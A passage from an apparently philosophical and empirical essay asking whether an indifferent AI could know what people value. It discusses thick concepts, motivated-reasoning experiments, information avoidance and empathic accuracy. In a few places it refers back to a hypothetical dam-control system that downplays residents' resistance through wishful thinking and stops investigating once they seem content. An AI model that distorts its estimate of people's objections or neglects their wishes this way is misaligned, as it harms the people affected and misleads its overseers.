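Philosophers call such words *thick*. Bernard Williams introduced the term in 1985, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*. "Cruel", "tactful" and "selfish" are thick because people use them both to describe an act and to praise or condemn it. "Wrong" is *thin* because it condemns an act without describing it much.

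On one theory, a thick word is a neutral description with an attitude attached. Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations*, repeats Allan Gibbard's example of an imaginary tribe with the word "gopa". When its members see someone kill an outsider in the face of danger, they conclude that the act is gopa and then glory in it. A visitor horrified by the killings could learn to use the word perfectly without glorying in them.

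McDowell attacked this theory in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives his argument in roughly these steps:

1. If "kind" were a neutral description plus an attitude, someone could learn exactly which acts it applies to without understanding why its users admire them.
2. Nobody could do that.
3. So "kind" is not a neutral description plus an attitude.

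McDowell's target was a theory about moral language, but the claim that nobody could do it also bears on what an indifferent system can know. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes examples from Margaret Little that make the claim plausible. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, but inflicting pain during a spinal tap is not. Little thinks that nobody can state what the cruel acts have in common without relying on the idea of cruelty.

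Suppose the residents call some of the dam system's actions high-handed. Opening the gates without notice is high-handed, unless a storm has left no time to warn anyone. A polite letter is high-handed if it arrives after the decision. An offer of money for the meadow is high-handed if nobody has asked whether it is for sale, though the same offer a month later might seem generous. A system that had learned to equate high-handedness with lack of notice would misjudge the storm, the letter and the offer. If McDowell is right, adding more neutral conditions would never fully correct it.

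This claim is stronger than the claim that goals choose what an agent learns. The system has already looked at the incidents, but even if it looked at a thousand more, it would look for the wrong kind of similarity.

However, McDowell's outsider both lacks concern and, in a passage that Croom quotes, is supposed to learn the word "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration". The argument therefore shows at most that the system must understand what the residents object to when they call something high-handed, which it could do without objecting to it too.

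### Understanding without sharing

Williams agreed with McDowell that nobody could pick up a thick word as a label for some odd collection of neutral features. But he thought that an observer such as an anthropologist could imagine a community's point of view, see what the word is for, and anticipate how people will use it, without holding their values. For example, an atheist historian can often tell which remarks a seventeenth-century congregation would have found blasphemous.

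In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) allows that someone could understand what people value without sharing those values. He writes that people can "share, or at least comprehend" how someone else sees a situation, and he explains in a note that a person can appreciate a way of thinking from outside if it has enough affinity with one of their own.

That condition suggests a better argument that indifferent machines can't know what people value. The historian doesn't believe in blasphemy, but she may hold other things sacred, perhaps her parents' graves, and she can use that experience to understand the congregation. A system that wants only electricity has never felt insulted or ashamed. So perhaps observers must care about something much as the people they study do, but need not care about those people.

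Neither philosopher's argument establishes this limit, though it would be a serious one. Even if people need to imagine themselves in someone else's place to anticipate a reaction, a machine might predict it in another way. Psychopaths are the usual human example of knowing without caring, because they seem to understand distress that doesn't move them, but the example is disputed.

According to *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* (2003), Williams also held that no amount of argument can bring someone to care about other people's welfare. He thought that someone who doesn't care needs something to expand her emotions, most probably a suitable upbringing. If he is right, she could follow every explanation of why the residents love their meadow and remain unmoved.

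### What a learner picks up

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply differently to McDowell's kind of argument in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). Adults point out a limited number of cruel acts to a child, who then recognises cruelty in new cases and mostly agrees with other speakers. This agreement would be hard to explain if cruel acts had nothing in common that one could describe in neutral terms. The child must therefore have learned a pattern, even if nobody can state it. An uncaring learner might then find the same pattern.

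They also give an example of how moral verdicts depend on descriptive facts. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it was wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and we change our minds. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we again think it was wrong.

McDowell had already answered the point about learning in *Virtue and Reason*. He thinks a few examples are enough to refine a pupil's sense of which situations are alike, because people share a nature and a way of life. The pupil therefore doesn't have to guess a formula from the examples.

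Any learner needs some such sense. Suppose ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the system gave notice, could affect whether an act is high-handed. These features can combine in 1,024 ways. A learner that knows the residents' verdict on 100 of these combinations still has 924 to judge, and 2⁹²⁴ ways of judging them would fit everything it has seen. McDowell borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who adds 2 correctly up to 1000 and then continues with 1004 and 1008, convinced that he is doing the same thing as before.

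McDowell's answer explains why children succeed, but it doesn't settle whether a learner with a different nature would succeed too. A machine whose sense of similarity differs from ours might need far more examples than a child does, but it can get far more. It can also study the people who use the word. If human nature makes the residents find the late letter high-handed, a good enough model of the residents will predict that judgment, even if high-handed acts have nothing else in common.

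Väyrynen doubts that the difficulty is special to evaluative words. A pattern may exist even if it is too complex for anyone to express. "Horse" and "red" are also notoriously hard to define in independent terms, but nobody concludes from this that only people who care about horses can recognise one.

### How to test the argument

The natural test is whether a system with no stake in a concept applies it to new cases as the people who use the concept do. Researchers could write new incidents at the dam and ask the system and a panel of residents which are high-handed. Some incidents should be unlike anything in the system's records. Others should come in pairs that differ only in one detail, like the storm, that reverses the verdict.

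Residents will sometimes disagree, so the standard should be how well they predict one another. If two residents typically agree on 85 per cent of the incidents, a system that agrees with a typical resident as often has done as well as an insider. If a short list of neutral rules does nearly as well, the test is too easy. The researchers would also need separate evidence that the system has no stake in the concept, such as how it behaves when nobody can penalise it.

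Language models are obvious candidates, since they can predict many of people's moral judgements. If one passed and really had no stake, this would show that applying the word doesn't require caring. It would not refute McDowell, because the model may have learned the point of the word, as Williams's observer does, from the many explanations in human writing of what people resent and why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an outsider who mastered such a word from non-evaluative similarities alone would count against McDowell. To test that, researchers would have to remove all evaluative language from the training data, which may not be practical for such a capable system.

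A failure would also need careful interpretation, because the system might have seen too few examples. It would support McDowell more strongly if more data corrected the system's mistakes about words like "horse" but not about words like "cruel".

### What a kind person knows

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell also makes a more ambitious argument, which would apply even to a system that passed this test:

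1. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and this reliable sensitivity is a form of knowledge.
2. What she notices is her whole reason for acting. If she needed a further incentive, such as a good reputation, the act would not be kind.
3. Her knowledge therefore fully explains her kind actions.
4. If someone else could have exactly the same knowledge and not act on it, the knowledge would not fully explain her actions. So nobody can.

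If this is right, an indifferent system could not learn what a kind person knows, whatever reward it was given, because anyone who knew it would act kindly.

An obvious objection is that people often see what kindness requires and don't do it. McDowell follows Aristotle in replying that such people don't see it clearly, because they want to do something else. He supports this by distinguishing virtue from self-control. When a brave person has reasons to stay, she doesn't regard the danger as a reason to run at all, not even an outweighed one. Someone who has to fight the urge to run still regards it as a reason, so McDowell concludes that the two see the situation differently.

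One could also say that a person who is moved to comfort a friend and a person who is not see the same situation but want different things. McDowell rejects this separation of seeing from wanting, but he concedes, for the sake of argument, that a person might know that a friend is in trouble and open to comfort without being moved. In his view, the unmoved person does not see this as the fact that matters, the one that makes it right to miss a party and go to the friend.

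The dam system could therefore know that flooding the meadow would break an old man's heart, that his neighbours would think this decisive, and that a kind person would cancel the plan for this reason alone. But on McDowell's account, it could not see the old man's grief *as* decisive.

That is a limit on knowing what is valuable, which is different from knowing what people value. The residents condemn high-handedness, and this would be true even if they were wrong to condemn it. Väyrynen similarly distinguishes the things people apply a word to from the things it correctly applies to. The knowing-without-caring claim is about what people value, so someone could accept McDowell's whole argument and still expect a machine to predict people's values very well without caring about any of them.

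The residents' considered wishes are a harder case. Suppose a year of reflection would bring the residents closer to the truth about how much the meadow matters. Someone who already knew that truth would find it easier to predict their conclusion. A system that couldn't know the truth would have to rely on the residents' psychology. It would have few examples to learn from, because people rarely spend a year thinking about one question. Williams also argued that reflection tends to unsettle a community's traditional concepts. The residents might stop thinking in terms of high-handedness, and a system that applies the word perfectly today might not foresee this.

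An observer who cares about the residents may not foresee it either. She has her own view of how much the meadow matters, and because she cares about them, she may be tempted to predict that they will come to agree with her.

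## Experiments on motivated reasoning in people

In the models of wishful thinking, one number determines how far an agent's wishes can move its beliefs. Its size in a real agent can't be derived from mathematics alone. Psychologists and economists have tried to measure the effect in people, and for a long time they disagreed about whether it existed.

### Wanting the truth and wanting a particular answer

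In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) reviewed the early evidence and distinguished two kinds of goals people can have when thinking about a question. Someone with an *accuracy goal* wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a *directional goal* wants to reach a particular answer.

Researchers usually create accuracy goals by raising the stakes of a mistake, for example by telling people that they will have to justify their judgments to others. People then rely less on first impressions, and in one set of studies they relied less on ethnic stereotypes when grading essays. In work by Philip Tetlock, the warning helped only if people heard it before they saw the information, which suggests that it made them read more carefully and not just answer more cautiously. In terms of rational inattention, an accuracy goal raises the penalty for error,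 so the person puts in more effort.

More effort doesn't always help, because people also need a better method. In another experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions paid more attention to irrelevant details about the person they were judging, and their predictions got worse.

According to Kunda, directional goals, by contrast, affect which memories a person retrieves and which rules of inference she applies. A student who wants to believe she will do well may remember her good marks more readily than her bad ones, and then think of reasons her personality suits academic work. She doesn't notice that she could have built the opposite case from other memories, so her conclusion seems objective to her.

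On this account, the bias is limited because people try to construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the unwelcome conclusion if they can't. Suppose a human manager ran the dam and hoped to flood the meadow. He might tell himself that people sign petitions out of politeness, but he would find it much harder to explain away residents already sitting in the road.

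Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning*, found recent support for this limit in Britain's Partygate scandal, over gatherings in government buildings during the Covid lockdowns. When a damaging video came out unexpectedly during a nationally representative survey, even supporters of the governing party rated the government's performance lower. Onishi argues that partisans have less room for motivated reasoning when the evidence of serious misconduct and the party responsible are both clear. Clear evidence can therefore change partisans' views, although they may still interpret it with some bias.

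### Waiting for the strip to turn green

*Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* (Decision Science News) quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of an experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992). Ditto and Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it would turn green. Green meant having the deficiency for some people and not having it for others. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour.

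People who hoped the test strip would turn green waited much longer before they accepted the result. Everyone saw the same unchanging strip, so the difference was in how much evidence they demanded before they stopped looking.

An unbiased person might have behaved in the same way, even without fear of the disease, because most people find bad news about their health surprising. Suppose someone reasonably thinks she has a 5 per cent chance of being deficient. If green means healthy, she is 95 per cent sure that the strip will turn green, and when it doesn't, she may suspect that it needs more time. If green means deficient, she expects the strip to stay unchanged, so she has little reason to wait.

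The experiment also tests when people stop gathering evidence, not how they interpret it. Someone who stops at a convenient moment could still correct for having done so, as could the dam system in the earlier example, which stopped investigating once the residents seemed content. To show that goals distort belief, an experiment has to give people the same evidence and starting beliefs but different wishes.

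### Farmers and Bakers

Mayraz describes a famous series of studies in which researchers assigned people to be the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit, then paid them for accurately predicting what the judge would award. The plaintiffs predicted larger awards, and the disagreement prevented settlements that would have benefited both sides. These studies came close to showing that people believe things because they are pleasant. But people preparing to argue a case may concentrate on their own side's arguments and remember those best. Accurate but one-sided memories could then explain the whole difference in predictions, without any motivated reasoning.

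Mayraz tried to close this loophole in an experiment with 145 Oxford students in 2011. Each student saw charts that he said showed past wheat prices (he had adapted them from real stock prices) and predicted the price on a later day. In half the sessions the students were "Farmers", who would sell wheat at that price and so gained if it was high. In the other half they were "Bakers", who would buy wheat and gained if it was low. In most sessions a difference of £1,000 in the wheat price was worth £1 to the student. Students also earned a bonus for accuracy. Both groups saw the same twelve charts, had the same task and had nobody to argue with.

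Farmers predicted prices £452 higher on average than Bakers did, with a standard error of £123. Possible prices ran from £4,000 to £16,000, so the gap was a little under 4 per cent of the range. If the two groups were equally biased in opposite directions, each was off by about £226.

This is more convincing because hedging would hide wishful thinking rather than look like it. A cautious Farmer has a reason to report too *low* a price, since he would then collect the accuracy bonus when his wheat sold badly. Mayraz also excluded 13 students who admitted shading their answers, and when he included them the gap fell to £390.

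The more confident students were more biased, as were those who believed that financial markets are predictable. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the students thought prices were unpredictable and so named whatever number they liked. If that were the case, the least confident students should have shown the largest bias.

Mayraz then varied the maximum bonus for accuracy between sessions, setting it at £1, £2 or £5. If people trade the pleasure of hope against the loss from mistakes, as in Brunnermeier and Parker's model, the bias at £5 should be a fifth of the bias at £1. The data contradicted that prediction (p < 0.014). The bias did not shrink as the bonus rose, which is what Mayraz's own model implies. It was larger for charts that left the students more uncertain, as both models predict.

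The result is good evidence against one model, but weaker evidence that incentives never matter. Only 26 students were offered a £2 bonus and 44 a £5 bonus, so the experiment might have missed a modest decline. The sums at stake were also small. The expected loss from a biased forecast grows with the square of the bias, so an error of £226 probably cost a student only pennies, even with the £5 bonus.

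### Trust in news

People already have opinions about politics, so the same test is harder to run on political questions. Thaler (2020) addressed this in *The Fake News Effect* by asking people about politically charged facts in a way that gave an unbiased reasoner nothing to learn.

In one question, Thaler asked participants to estimate the American murder rate in 2016. The rate had been 54 per million in 2008, before Barack Obama became president. Each person gave a *median*, a number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. Participants then received a message saying either that the answer was above their number or that it was below. The message came at random from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants then estimated how likely it was that the source was True News.

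If someone's number really is her median, she should think that True News and Fake News were each as likely to say "above" as "below". Neither message is then evidence about its source, so if she trusts "above" more than "below", something else is influencing her. Thaler predicted that Republicans would trust "above" more, since it suggests that crime got worse under a Democratic president, and that Democrats would trust "below" more.

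He ran the experiment online with about 1,000 Americans, asking about nine political topics, including refugees, climate change and gun laws. On average, people thought a message favouring their party was 9 percentage points (standard error 0.6) more likely to come from True News than a message against it. The gap was clear on eight of the nine topics, and a replication a year later gave similar results. Trust in messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, was between these two levels, so people both overtrusted messages favouring their party and undertrusted messages against it.

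The gap was wider among stronger partisans. Thaler's estimates imply a gap of about 14 points for someone who rated one party at 100 and the other at 0.

People also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on the political topics. This happened because their first guesses already leaned towards their party's view. The truth therefore tended to lie in the unwelcome direction, while Fake News tended to place the answer even further towards their party's view.

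### Motive or prior belief?

Critics in the 1970s argued that every apparent case of motivated reasoning had another explanation. According to Kunda, they held that people draw flattering conclusions about themselves because those conclusions seem plausible given what they already believe. Researchers have since revived the dispute in a more precise, mathematical form.

People scrutinise an argument more closely when it conflicts with their prior beliefs, a finding that Edwards and Smith (1996) describe as widely accepted. This is often good sense, though it may look like bias. Someone whose bathroom scales show that she gained twenty kilos overnight should check the scales. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have made this point about political experiments. Democrats and Republicans start with different beliefs, so if they judge the same study differently, party loyalty need not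 be the reason.

Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, proves this point for a natural model of how wishes affect beliefs. In the model, anyone with a directional motive has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a person with no such motive who would hold identical beliefs whatever evidence the two of them saw.

The formula for wishful thinking shows how this can happen. Suppose one manager of the dam has evidence that puts the chance of the residents' acceptance at 0.3, but his wishes multiply the odds by 2.72, so he believes the chance is 0.54. A second manager has no stake in the plan but has always thought the chance was 0.54. Both then hear a report that is three times as likely if the residents will accept, and both move to 0.78. They will also agree after any further report, so an experimenter could not tell from their responses to news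 which one was thinking wishfully.

Little concludes that comparing how partisans respond to information can't help detect motivated reasoning. This undercuts many studies, including some that claimed to find no bias. It doesn't show that the bias is absent, since people with and without it could respond in the same way.

In the example, the second manager's starting belief stands in for the first manager's wish. Despite the theorem, an experimenter can separate the two by changing the wish while leaving the evidence alone. Mayraz did this by randomly assigning people to be Farmers or Bakers. The two groups had no reason to start with different views about wheat, so a difference in prior beliefs can't explain the systematic gap between them. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing*, reports that scholars now mostly agree that a valid test must manipulate the motive in this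 way. He argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly in politics, because it is hard to assign someone a party in an experiment.

Thaler didn't assign parties either. His design accounts for prior beliefs by building each message around the median a person reports, which works only if people report their medians correctly. If people actually thought there was a 55 per cent chance, instead of 50, that the answer lay on their party's side of the number they gave, even unbiased reasoners would show about the same 9-point gap. Thaler acknowledges that such systematic misreporting would fit his results. It might happen if people gave a hasty first guess, then thought harder when they saw the message and moved towards their party's view.

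He has some evidence against this. People spent almost the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages (14.6 and 14.8 seconds). The gap also remained among people whose stated upper and lower bounds were equally far from their guess, and these people are less likely to have confused the median with some other number. His result probably reflects motive, but it depends on an assumption that Mayraz's result doesn't require.

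Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning*, propose another test. An unbiased reasoner ends up with the same beliefs whichever of two facts she learns first. But if one of the facts gives people a motive, it may affect how they interpret what they learn next. In their first study they therefore vary whether people learn which party endorsed a ballot proposition before or after they get other information about it.

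The philosopher Neil Levy takes the case for rationality further. In *Bad Beliefs* (2022), he argues that people who reject the expert consensus on climate change, evolution or vaccines are, in central cases, responding appropriately to evidence. Nobody can check climate science alone, so everyone relies on *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about which sources are reliable and what other people have concluded. Those who end up with bad beliefs defer to unreliable sources, much as a tourist gets lost by following a map that pranksters have altered.

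Levy thinks people decide whom to trust partly by whether a speaker shares their values. Two people with different goals might then trust different experts and reach very different beliefs, even though neither believed anything because it was pleasant. Their goals would affect the accuracy of their beliefs without changing which subjects they learned about or biasing how they read the evidence. The remedy would be better sources rather than training in logic, since their reasoning would already be sound.

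Levy may well be right about vaccines, where almost everything a person knows comes from others. His account applies much less to the Farmers and Bakers, who looked at a chart and had nobody to defer to. Misleading sources and different prior beliefs probably explain much of what people once attributed to motive, but a smaller effect of motive remains when experimenters remove both.

### When people approve of bias

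Cusimano and Lombrozo (2021), in *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*, review studies in which people openly recommended biased beliefs to others. Kunda's account, which assumes that people want to be objective and fail to notice when they aren't, therefore doesn't always hold.

In one study, participants read about someone whose spouse was terminally ill. A doctor had said that the chance of recovery was low, but staying optimistic would make the spouse's last months easier. Participants said what the person would believe on the evidence alone, then what the person ought to believe. Their second answers were more optimistic. In another study, a newlywed had evidence that his chance of divorce was 70 per cent. Participants judged him more justified in putting the chance at zero than at 70 per cent, although most agreed that the evidence pointed to divorce.

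People approve of bias only in some situations. Participants thought that someone deciding whether to open a small business should judge its chances accurately, but that someone who had already opened it should be overconfident. On this view, an inaccurate belief is acceptable when it will help a person persist, but not when it will guide a choice.

These were judgments about characters in stories, and people may be stricter or more lenient with themselves. But they suggest that some bias persists because people see nothing wrong with it, so a person who could easily correct a belief may choose not to. Cusimano and Lombrozo distinguish such bias from the choice of what to study, where almost everyone, including scientists, agrees that values should play a part.

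### How large the bias is

The cleaner experiments find small effects. Thaler's 9-point gap means that people put the odds of a party-friendly message being true about 1.2 times higher than those of a neutral one. If the dam's manager shifted the odds by that much, his estimate of the chance of acceptance would rise from 0.30 to 0.34, compared with the 0.54 that the formula gave at θ = 1. The dam system in the earliest example turned a 90 per cent chance of resistance into 20 per cent, which shifts the odds by a factor of 36. That is equivalent to applying Thaler's average distortion nearly twenty times.

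The bias might build up as people receive more information. In Thaler's model, people distort each new piece of information, whereas in Mayraz's the wish counts only once, as though it were part of the starting evidence. Under Thaler's model, a manager who read ten reports about the meadow and misread each by the same factor would go from a probability of 0.30 to about 0.73. Nobody knows whether the effect builds up over months, because the experiments lasted about an hour and the messages were about different questions.

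Whether people respond more to good news than to bad depends on the setting. Thaler lists eight experiments on this question, of which three found that they do and five did not. One reason is that people in such experiments respond too little to news of any kind, and this larger error can hide a small bias.

### Do higher stakes or greater ability shrink it?

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,714 people had to recognise visual patterns. Some patterns could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money, and people were less likely to identify those correctly. This bias was stronger when the patterns were more ambiguous. Higher pay for accuracy seemed to reduce it only when mental effort could make the pattern less ambiguous.

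Stakes appear to reduce bias by leading people to find more evidence, which leaves less room for wishful thinking. When there is no more evidence to find, the bias can survive a larger bonus. This fits what Mayraz found, since a student with a £5 bonus could study the wheat chart for longer, but the chart didn't contain the future price. It also fits Kunda's observation that wanting to be accurate helps only people who have a better method available.

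None of these experiments made bias ruinous, however. Thaler also paid for accuracy, but under his scoring rule, someone who biased an answer by 4.5 points would lose only about 0.2 points out of 100 on average. People may not bother to correct an error when the penalty is so small. The studies are therefore better evidence about everyday opinions than about decisions that affect someone's livelihood.

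If stakes work by prompting a search for evidence, they would give a capable system a reason to interview the residents, as described earlier. They would help less with a question that no interview could settle, such as how the residents will feel about the reservoir in twenty years.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, found little evidence that more analytic people show more political bias. They were testing the idea that if people believe what they want whenever they can justify it, those who are better at constructing justifications should be able to believe more of what they want. They measured analytic thinking with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, and compared people's political beliefs after new information with those of an unbiased reasoner. The more analytic people consistently ended up closer to the unbiased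 standard.

That is encouraging, but people who update well from a biased starting point still keep some of the bias, and this kind of comparison can't show where the starting point came from. More analytic people may also differ from others in ways the test doesn't measure. Thaler's data are less encouraging. Once he accounted for party preference, education, age and income each changed the size of the bias by no more than 3 points. Education is only a rough guide to reasoning ability, but if ability greatly reduced the bias, education would probably have had a larger effect.

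People's beliefs about what good reasoning requires may matter as much as their skill at it. According to Cusimano and Lombrozo, people who more strongly endorse considering evidence against their own views forecast events more accurately, from basketball games to world affairs. This is also a correlation, but it suggests that a highly skilled reasoner who saw no need to be impartial might keep a bias that a less skilled but more careful reasoner would correct.

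These findings give little support to the idea that intelligence makes a reasoner more prone to wishful thinking, and some support to the idea that it makes a reasoner less prone. But they cover only human levels of intelligence and human motives. Engelmann and colleagues tested whether people think wishfully to relieve anxiety, and Thaler's participants had party loyalties. A machine that felt neither anxiety nor party loyalty might have no motive for wishful thinking, however intelligent it was.

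## How well people know the wishes of others they do not care about

The experiments on motivated reasoning mostly tested beliefs about prices, politics and people's own prospects. People also form beliefs about what others want, and care about some of them far more than others. Cases where people are indifferent to someone are therefore the nearest existing test of the claim that an agent can know what others want without caring about it. These cases raise the questions of whether people can work out the wishes of someone they don't care about and whether they bother to.

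### Declining to look

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Larson and Capra (2009) describe and repeat an experiment that Dana, Weber and Kuang published in 2007 on whether people bother to find out how their choices affect others. One person chooses between option A, which pays her $6, and option B, which pays her $5. Her choice also determines what a second, anonymous person gets. In the conflicting version, the second person gets $1 from A and $5 from B. In the harmless version, these amounts are swapped, so A is better for both.

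When choosers knew they were playing the conflicting version, 74 per cent gave up a dollar so that the other person would get four more. Other choosers saw only their own payments, but they could click a button to find out which version it was. About half didn't click, and in the conflicting version only 37 per cent gave up the dollar.

Suppose a chooser values each dollar the other person gets at c dollars of her own. If she doesn't look, the other person can expect $3 from either option, so she should choose A, which is worth 6 + 3c to her. If she looks, she can choose A in the harmless version, worth 6 + 5c, and B in the conflicting one, worth 5 + 5c. The average is 5.5 + 5c, so looking gains her 2c − 0.5, and she should look if c is above 0.25. She would also choose B if she knew she was in the conflicting version and c was above 0.25. On this model, about three quarters of the choosers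 should have clicked.

Larson and Capra suspected that some people had avoided the click because it took effort or delayed their payment. They replaced it with a choice between two folders, one that revealed the other person's payments and one that did not. Choosers took their money from envelopes, so even the experimenters couldn't tell who had done what. Fifty-three per cent opened the folder without the information, and all of them chose A. In the conflicting version, 78 per cent chose B when they had to know the consequences, but only 22 per cent did when they could avoid knowing. The experiment was very small, with only 27 of the 54 students making choices.

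*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this type. Forty per cent avoided easily available information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. Big Think points out that most participants were European or American and made a single decision in a laboratory. However, the pattern does not seem limited to those regions. *Reluctant altruism* (Vu and Molho, 2025) reports a later experiment with 7,978 people in 20 countries, in which the gap was 20 percentage points.

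A chooser who doesn't click has no false belief, because she thinks the two versions are equally likely and her evidence supports that. Her goals have affected what she learns, so this is selection rather than distortion. The dam system didn't look into the festival because the answer was useless to it, whereas the chooser may avoid the answer because she wants both to get the sixth dollar and to think well of herself, and knowing would force her to give up one of them. Like Caplin and Leahy's hopeful agent, she can be better off without free information, because information affects her feelings as well as her decisions.

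Someone needs a conscience to have this motive for avoiding information. In the 20-country experiment, people who were more prone to guilt than to shame gave more in every condition, but their generosity also fell further when they could avoid the information. An agent with c = 0 and no self-image to protect would have no use for the information, but also no reason to refuse payment for looking at it. Seeking excuses is a weakness of people who care a little, so it is weak evidence about whether an indifferent system would learn what people want.

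### How much of the ignorance is an excuse?

The meta-analysis also found that people who chose to look gave more than people who received the information automatically. Vu and Molho take this, together with the overall fall in giving, as evidence that some people use ignorance as an excuse. Another explanation also fits. Selfish people may not look because the answer wouldn't change their choice, which leaves a more generous group among those who do. Some generous people may not look because they aren't paying attention, which would lower overall giving.

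Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tried to separate these explanations in six studies with 6,421 people. In their control condition, the game is the same but the chooser's payment goes to a third person. The chooser then has no selfish option and needs no excuse, so any remaining ignorance must have another cause.

| Who gets the two payments | Share of choosers who avoided the information |
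|---|---|
| Chooser and another person | 62–73% |
| Two other people | 41–56% |
| Chooser gets both | 55% |
| Chooser and another person, but the chooser must first say whether she wants the information | 21% |

By comparing the first two rows within each study, Exley and Kessler attribute only 14 to 34 per cent of the avoidance to people's concern for their image. The third row is the most surprising, because more than half of the choosers passed up information that would have benefited only them. These choosers received both payments, and the stakes were a tenth of those in the original game. A chooser's best option paid 90 cents on average if she didn't look and $1.05 if she did.

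Exley and Kessler suggest inattention, confusion and laziness as explanations. These would account for the sharp fall when choosers had to answer a direct question about the information. Indifference to the other person doesn't seem to be the main cause. In a version where helping took nothing from anyone, 92 per cent of people who knew which option was better for the other person chose it.

Many people would therefore have helped but didn't find out how, even though it took only one click. Mild goodwill doesn't reliably lead people to look. A human manager vaguely fond of the residents might leave their petition unopened for weeks, while an indifferent manager whose job required him to read every petition would know what was in it.

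### Guessing what someone is thinking

To find out whether people can understand those they don't care about, researchers need a measure of accuracy. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds* (Hodges, Kezer and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common one, developed by the psychologist William Ickes. Researchers film someone in conversation, then play her the recording, stopping at certain points so she can report what she was thinking or feeling. Other people watch the same recording and write down their guesses. Independent judges compare the guesses with her reports.

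Psychologists call the result *empathic accuracy*. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, judges gave a guess 2 points if it had essentially the same content as the report, 1 if it was similar and 0 if it was different. Men earned only about 20 per cent of the available points for guessing their partners' thoughts. Because the test involves guessing the content of a passing thought, this score doesn't mean that they misunderstood their partners four fifths of the time. But with scores this low, an indifferent observer could match a loving one without being especially accurate.

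Some researchers now want to drop the word "empathic" because it suggests that accurate people are kind. *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* gives the example of a poker player who reads an opponent to take his money. Even so, kindness and accuracy often go together in the published research. Hodges and colleagues collected 79 papers that used Ickes's method and found 14 that related accuracy to how well people treated others, very broadly defined. In 13 of these, more accurate people behaved better in at least some respect.

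Hodges and colleagues doubt that accuracy makes people kind. They think it more likely that kind people try to be accurate when it helps them be kind, and that people with other aims try when it serves those aims. Thirty of the 79 papers studied romantic couples, caregivers or counsellors, who usually know the people they are trying to read. One early study found that people read those close to them better than strangers did because they knew more about what was being discussed, for instance when the conversation turned to another place or time. An observer who didn't care about the person but had enough information about them could have the same advantage.

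Caring can also make people less accurate. Hodges and colleagues cite a study in which people listened to their partners discuss how attractive other people were. Those who found the discussion threatening to their relationship were worse at reading their partners' thoughts. A stranger would have had no relationship to protect. The study didn't show, however, whether the listeners' mistakes were comforting ones.

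### Paying people to understand

In *Gender Differences and Motivation in Empathic Accuracy*, Klein and Hodges had students watch a recording of another student and guess what she was thinking and feeling. Women did better than men only if they had first answered questions about how much sympathy they felt for her. In a further study, Klein and Hodges paid $2 for each exactly correct guess and $1 for each partly correct one. Both sexes improved, and the difference between them disappeared. The men had apparently been able to understand the speaker all along but had not been trying as hard as the women.

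The money may not explain the whole difference between the two groups. Ridinger and McBride (2015), in *Money Affects Theory of Mind Differently by Gender*, point out that the instructions to the paid students also stressed the importance of trying their best, while the unpaid students got no such encouragement.

Effort doesn't improve every kind of social perception. *Motivation and interpersonal sensitivity* (Hall, Blanch and colleagues, 2009) reports 11 experiments with 1,369 students that used money, appeals to pride and other encouragement. None of these made students better at tests that relied on faces, gestures or tone of voice. Encouragement did help them remember what someone had said, but in those experiments it was a warning about the test or a request to try hard, not money.

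This fits what Klein and Hodges found, because people's scores on Ickes's measure depend much more on words than on body language, and someone who listens harder picks up more of the words. But as Hall and colleagues note, trying harder can't give observers background knowledge they lack, and it may disrupt judgments that people normally make without thinking. Similarly, in the studies of wishful thinking, higher pay for accuracy helped mainly when there was more evidence to find.

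Payment may also weaken the motives people already have. Ridinger and McBride asked 238 students to identify emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Paying 40 cents per correct answer raised men's scores but lowered women's, and the effect was stronger when four students competed for a single $40 prize. When the money went to a charity, scores did not change significantly. Ridinger and McBride suggest that money displaced an interest in the task that women already had. Each condition included only 18 to 41 people of each sex, so the difference between men and women may not be reliable. If their explanation is right, though, self-interest can displace concern and leave people less accurate than they were without payment.

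Self-interest seems to be a fairly good substitute for care in a short task that pays for correct answers, when those answers are in what people say. Hodges and colleagues describe salespeople, lawyers and military commanders who need to know what others are thinking to profit from it or defeat them. However, the experiments added payment without removing care, since the students presumably had some ordinary sympathy for the person on the screen.

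Outside the laboratory, few people are paid just to understand someone. A salesperson earns her commission when the client buys, so she has no reason to keep listening once she knows enough to close the sale. The formal models predict this when errors no longer affect the goal. Hodges and colleagues compare reading minds to memorising phone numbers. Some people are better at it than others, but whether they try matters more, and nobody tries to memorise every number. A friend may keep trying to understand the client after the sale, when there is no more money to earn from it.

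### Does power make people less attentive?

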